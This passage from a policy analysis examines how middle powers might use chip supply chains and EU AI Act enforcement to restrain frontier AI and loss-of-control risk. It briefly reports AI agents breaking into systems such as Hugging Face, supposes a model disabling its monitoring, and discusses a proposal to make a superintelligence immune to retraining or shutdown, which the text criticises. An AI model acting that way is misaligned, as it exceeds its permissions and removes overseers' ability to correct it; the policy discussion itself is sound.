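Delay would also weaken a treaty's terms, even if no superintelligence appeared. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If states had agreed in September 2026 to ban training runs above 10^26 operations, and the ban took effect 29 months later, then even at the slowest of those rates developers could legally train a model that would have taken 1.4 × 10^27 operations when states chose the limit, or 14 times the limit. With a delay of 49 months, it would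 be about 89 times the limit. The negotiators would need a way to lower the limit every year without ratifying the treaty again.

Barnett thinks some obstacles to restraint can be reversed, including governments' refusal to accept inspections, but that releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. Nobody can recall a released model, whereas deminers could still clear mines laid before the landmine ban.

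## Chips, markets and other leverage over the leading states

Some lagging states have more power over AI than campaigners had over landmines. Their companies supply machines, parts, chips and memory that the leading American developers could not quickly replace, and the European Union controls access to a market of about 450 million people. Landmine campaigners could embarrass a government that kept its mines, but they had little power to impose economic losses on it.

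Leverage is the power to penalize someone who refuses a demand. Persuasion through norms changes what people think they ought to do, or how others will judge them if they refuse. A Dutch minister who asks American developers to admit outside evaluators is using persuasion, and adds leverage by threatening to stop exports of chipmaking machines until they agree. The two can work together, since a threat looks less like extortion when many governments already support the demand.

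Some writers think lagging states should rely on persuasion. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that middle powers cannot enforce a pause in AI development but can draft rules that distrustful rivals would not propose to each other. It favours rules that benefit a state even if its rivals break them, such as requiring a person to authorise any use of lethal force. A limit on training would not benefit a state whose rivals broke it.

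### Who supplies the chips

| Supplier | What its companies provide | Main limit on the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Machines that print circuits on silicon | The machines contain American parts and technology |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for the Dutch machines | The parts reach chipmakers only inside those machines |
| Japan | Light-sensitive coatings and other chipmaking equipment | Japan relies on American forces for its defence |
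| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced AI chips | Taiwan relies on American support against China |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | An American company, Micron, also makes it |

The Dutch company ASML has the strongest position of any single supplier. Its machines use light to print patterns on silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths can print smaller features. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and ASML makes every EUV machine in the world. A laser made by the German company Trumpf produces the light by heating 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and mirrors from another German company, Zeiss, direct the light onto the wafer.

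A competitor could not easily copy EUV lithography, Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, because developing it cost tens of billions of dollars and much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who work beside the machines. Canon has spent years on an alternative that stamps patterns onto the wafer, but nobody has yet made stamps that last.

An embargo on new EUV machines would take a long time to affect AI developers. ASML makes about 70 of them a year, and chipmakers could keep using the ones they already own. ASML might disrupt chip production sooner by withdrawing the engineers who service those machines. Taiwan and South Korea could affect developers faster still by withholding chips and memory, which every new AI data centre needs.

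Another problem with a Dutch embargo is that most EUV machines go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so the embargo would hurt these two other lagging states before it hurt AI companies in California.

Withholding ASML's chipmaking machines would not restrain the United States and China equally. Export controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, and later controls cover many of its older models. The Dutch government therefore has little left to withhold from Chinese developers. It could slow American developers, but Washington would see that as helping China.

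### What European law requires on loss of control

The European Union has a different kind of leverage, because it can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the market. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires companies that sell the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that come with the most powerful capabilities. A code of practice describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Meta had not as of May 2026, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

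The part of the code that covers these risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names loss of control as one of four that every signatory must assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For loss of control, developers have to consider such causes as self-replication, deception and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. They agree to four main duties:

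- *Set limits in advance.* The company defines levels of risk, explains which it considers acceptable and describes the safeguards it would need at each.
- *Justify the release.* By the time a model goes on sale, the company gives the EU's AI Office a report on why the risks are acceptable and what could change that judgement. It generally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months.
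- *Admit outside evaluators.* Independent experts test the model with adequate time and access. This can include access to a version with the fewest safeguards.
- *Report serious incidents.* The deadline depends on the harm. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

These duties are much more specific than those in the Paris Declaration, but a developer can still avoid some of them. It doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. It also proposes its own definition of acceptable risk.

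The incident deadlines run from the day a company learns that its model was involved. If the Medicare break-in had hit a European health service, OpenAI would have had five days to report it, instead of the weeks it took. But the code requires companies to report to European authorities, so it would not have helped Australia unless those authorities passed the warning on.

The law's biggest gap concerns models used only inside the company that built them. The Act applies to companies because they put models on the European market, and the code then covers those models during development too. If a developer trained a model in California only for its own research and never sold it in Europe, the EU would have a much weaker claim to inspect it, even though that model might be the one most likely to escape control.

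### Enforcement after the 2026 amendments

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These rules cover particular uses of AI. The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed, so the AI Office gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists loss of control and AI acting outside human control among the risks that developers must address.

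The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter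 #115*, describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go further, with evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with companies "a first tool of choice" and reserves stronger powers for cases where dialogue fails. This may be sensible for a regulator that needs the companies' technical help, but it lets developers expect several rounds of discussion before any penalty.

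The AI Office also has few staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through. Benifei used the case to call for more active enforcement, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026).

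### Whether European rules change models elsewhere

Other lagging states would benefit if developers followed the European rules everywhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise a disagreement about whether they will. One side argues that a company can sell the same model worldwide and give European authorities more paperwork, so the rules need not change anything outside Europe. The other replies that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

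The second argument is stronger for outside evaluation. If evaluators find that a model sold in Germany tries to disable its monitoring, the finding also applies to the same model in Kenya, even if Kenya has no law of its own. But Kenya would benefit only if the evaluators or the EU published the result, and the code lets companies remove sensitive information from what they publish.

A developer could respond to European pressure by leaving the market. If it earned 15% of its turnover in the EU, leaving would cost it five times as much revenue each year as a single maximum fine, so it would probably rather comply or pay. But European hospitals and companies would lose access to the model if it left. The more they depend on the model, the more the developer would lose by leaving and the less the Commission will want to force it out.

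### Should lagging states try to stop superintelligence?

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed the most forceful use of leverage. They want middle powers to work together to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for the United States or China. They argue that middle powers can neither win the race nor control how others run it. They say middle powers would lose if nobody controlled the resulting system, and also if one country did, because that country could dominate everyone else.

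Members of the proposed coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and refuse AI services from states outside it. If a state crossed agreed red lines, all members would respond at once, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions, and finally with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence, treating dangerous AI research as if it were an armed attack. Acting together is meant to stop the target from punishing members one at a time. As the coalition grew, each superpower might also see joining as a way to isolate the other.

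The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily pass the first threshold, but they have only about 9% of the world's people. To pass the second, they would need India or several other populous states, many of which have more urgent concerns than superintelligence.

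Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* praises the plan for being honest about what stopping superintelligence would take, but calls it "an outright impossible sell". A member that broke ranks early could expect a large reward from Washington, and the plan gives members no easy way to back down. Its supporters also acknowledge that a superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept even total isolation for a few years in the hope of never needing anyone else again. Unless members were prepared to go to war, their threats would then have the least effect when the danger was greatest.

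Leicht argues that any attempt to use middle powers to influence American AI development, including this plan, rests on false assumptions. In Leicht's view, the US government will not let others decide how its companies build AI. Europe could spread its data protection rules abroad because few senior politicians were paying attention at the time, but they are now watching AI closely. If a European rule became a real burden, the companies would ask Washington to threaten retaliation and Europe would give way. Leicht accepts that countries in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage, but says using it would be "economically suicidal".

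Leicht also thinks these attempts do damage, because they let American opponents dismiss safety rules as foreign and reduce safety advocates' influence in middle powers whose governments want advice on their own security and prosperity. Leicht thinks advocates should help those governments defend against AI misuse and share in AI's economic benefits. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

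Leicht is probably right about hard limits on American development, since President Trump has rejected even modest international rules. The argument is weaker against transparency. Most leading American developers have signed the EU code, and Leicht considers its safety chapter effective but doubts that the EU will enforce it when doing so would harm its interests. The Commission has not yet tested this by demanding something a developer badly wants to refuse. Hardly anyone outside Europe has tried. Schwab and colleagues concluded in August that there was not yet enough published evidence to answer the sceptical case, and they think governments can close many gaps in their own laws before any international agreement.

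Leicht's alternative also leaves much of the loss-of-control problem unsolved. Better cyber defences would help a hospital keep out a runaway agent, but would not help the developer regain control of it.

### Access, sovereignty or restraint

Governments could also use their leverage to avoid being shut out of AI. Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to build superintelligence first, but thinks the United States needs its allies' chips and support to stay ahead of China. It suggests that middle powers demand the same access to frontier AI as American customers. If the United States refused, they would threaten to supply chips and equipment to China instead. They might later ask for kill switches on American data centres, so they could respond if Washington broke the deal.

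If this failed to keep them strong, Forethought would have them demand a guarantee of sovereignty, under which any American superintelligence must be built to refuse to crush other states. The guarantee would mean little if American officials could retrain the system, replace it or turn it off. Forethought admits that preventing this would require permanently handing military and political power to AI, which might "seem insane" to the United States. The demand is also the opposite of a control norm, because it would protect other countries by preventing people from correcting an AI system.

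The threat to supply China has its own problems. American export rules already cover ASML's sales there, because the machines contain American technology. If the sales went ahead anyway, they would help a second leading state build more powerful models, with no promise of restraint from either China or the United States.

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at Carnegie set out four scenarios based on how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives. The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has both the ability and a strong reason to restrict access. A country that supplies something American developers need has the best chance of avoiding a cut-off. The researchers find that being such a supplier is valuable in almost every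 scenario, and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most.

Two other proposals concern how to gain bargaining power. Chatham House recommends that countries with industrial strengths try to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has. Brookings suggests that middle powers pool capabilities that require scale and commit to buying from one another, particularly in industrial AI, where American companies are less entrenched.

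A government can use its leverage only once, which makes it harder to enforce norms on loss of control. If South Korea promises to keep supplying memory in return for access to the best models, it cannot easily threaten to stop when a developer refuses an inspection. In Chokepoint World, where loss of control might also be most likely, most governments would probably choose access over enforcing these norms.

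### Starting with Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, share the aim of Conjecture and ControlAI but would begin with the leading states. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They assume that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They also argue that a halt must be global, because they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

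Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training.

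The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement. Other states would join the agreement in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. The council could later admit states with particular leverage over AI development.

Under this plan, the supplier states would help carry out an agreement instead of forcing the leading states into one. Inspectors could not track new chips without help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which could ask for a seat on the council in exchange. This would be far safer for them than an embargo against the United States. But they would have to wait for the leading states to agree, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. Conjecture and ControlAI would reply that it will never exist unless someone applies pressure first.

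### A Dutch embargo to secure outside evaluators

Talks between the United States and the Netherlands in 2022–24 are the best evidence of how much leverage ASML gives the Dutch in a dispute. Dylan, a Harvard researcher who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former officials from both governments. The United States wanted to stop ASML from selling China its best chipmaking machines from the generation before EUV. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 and imposed controls in June, but issued licences that let ASML keep shipping for several months. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

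The two governments had agreed on the timetable, so the delay was not a sign of Dutch leverage, and the Dutch revoked some licences soon after American officials learned how many machines ASML was sending. Washington also had a stronger option, the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". None of the former American officials said they had held back for fear of Dutch retaliation. The main reason they gave was that they valued the alliance, though a different president might not.

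Suppose the Dutch government stopped all exports of EUV machines until the leading American developers let independent evaluators test their most capable internal models.

A halt in sales would hurt ASML and its suppliers first. If ASML normally sells 70 machines a year at €200 million each, a six-month halt would delay the sale of 35 machines, worth €7 billion. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would then have to postpone new production lines. American developers would be affected last, as chips became scarcer and more expensive for all buyers.

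Admitting evaluators would hurt the developers much less than a long chip shortage, so some might want to accept, but the US government could tell them to refuse. If the Netherlands won this concession with an embargo, other suppliers might try the same to win further concessions.

The foreign direct product rule would help the United States less than it did in 2023, because the rule can block sales but cannot force ASML to sell. An ASML subsidiary builds the light source for EUV machines in San Diego, and the United States could cut off that supply, but doing so would stop production of the machines it wanted. It would more likely retaliate with tariffs, less intelligence sharing or threats to reduce its role in Europe's defence. It could also cut off Dutch access to frontier models, as it did for foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

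No other supplier could simply take over ASML's orders. Nikon competes only in the older type of machine. But other governments could undermine the embargo indirectly. Taiwan and South Korea would press the Dutch to end it, and Washington could offer any supplier better access to American models in return for staying out of it. A long dispute would also encourage the United States to pay for an alternative to ASML, which would arrive too late to settle that dispute but would weaken the next Dutch threat.

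A threat is credible if the state would still want to carry it out after the other side refused. Suppose the Dutch government values outside evaluation at €5 billion and expects the embargo, with retaliation, to cost the country €8 billion. It would lose €3 billion even if the embargo were certain to succeed, so Washington would have good reason to doubt that it would follow through. A smaller threat, such as delaying one machine, might be more credible. If the delay costs €200 million before retaliation and has a 10% chance of working, its expected benefit is €500 million, so it would be worthwhile as long as retaliation cost less than €300 million. But the United States could easily wait out a delay of one machine, so even 10% may be too high.

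Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies, would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power would, and could not force it to give in by escalating the dispute. The Netherlands meets the first condition, probably fails the second and, acting alone, almost certainly fails the third.

A joint embargo with Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would hurt the United States more, since new supplies of chips and memory could stop within weeks. But Taiwan depends on American support against China, and South Korea and Japan rely on American forces. The suppliers that could hurt AI developers fastest are therefore among the most vulnerable to American pressure.

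The EU could pursue much the same demand at less risk through the AI Act. The code already provides for outside evaluators, the rules apply to Mistral as well as to American companies, and the Commission can escalate from a question to a fine to an order to withdraw a model. Washington might still retaliate, but the threat of an ASML embargo could help deter it. A Dutch government that would never start an embargo over evaluators might well start one in response to a severe attack on Europe's economy, so the United States would have more reason to take that threat seriously.
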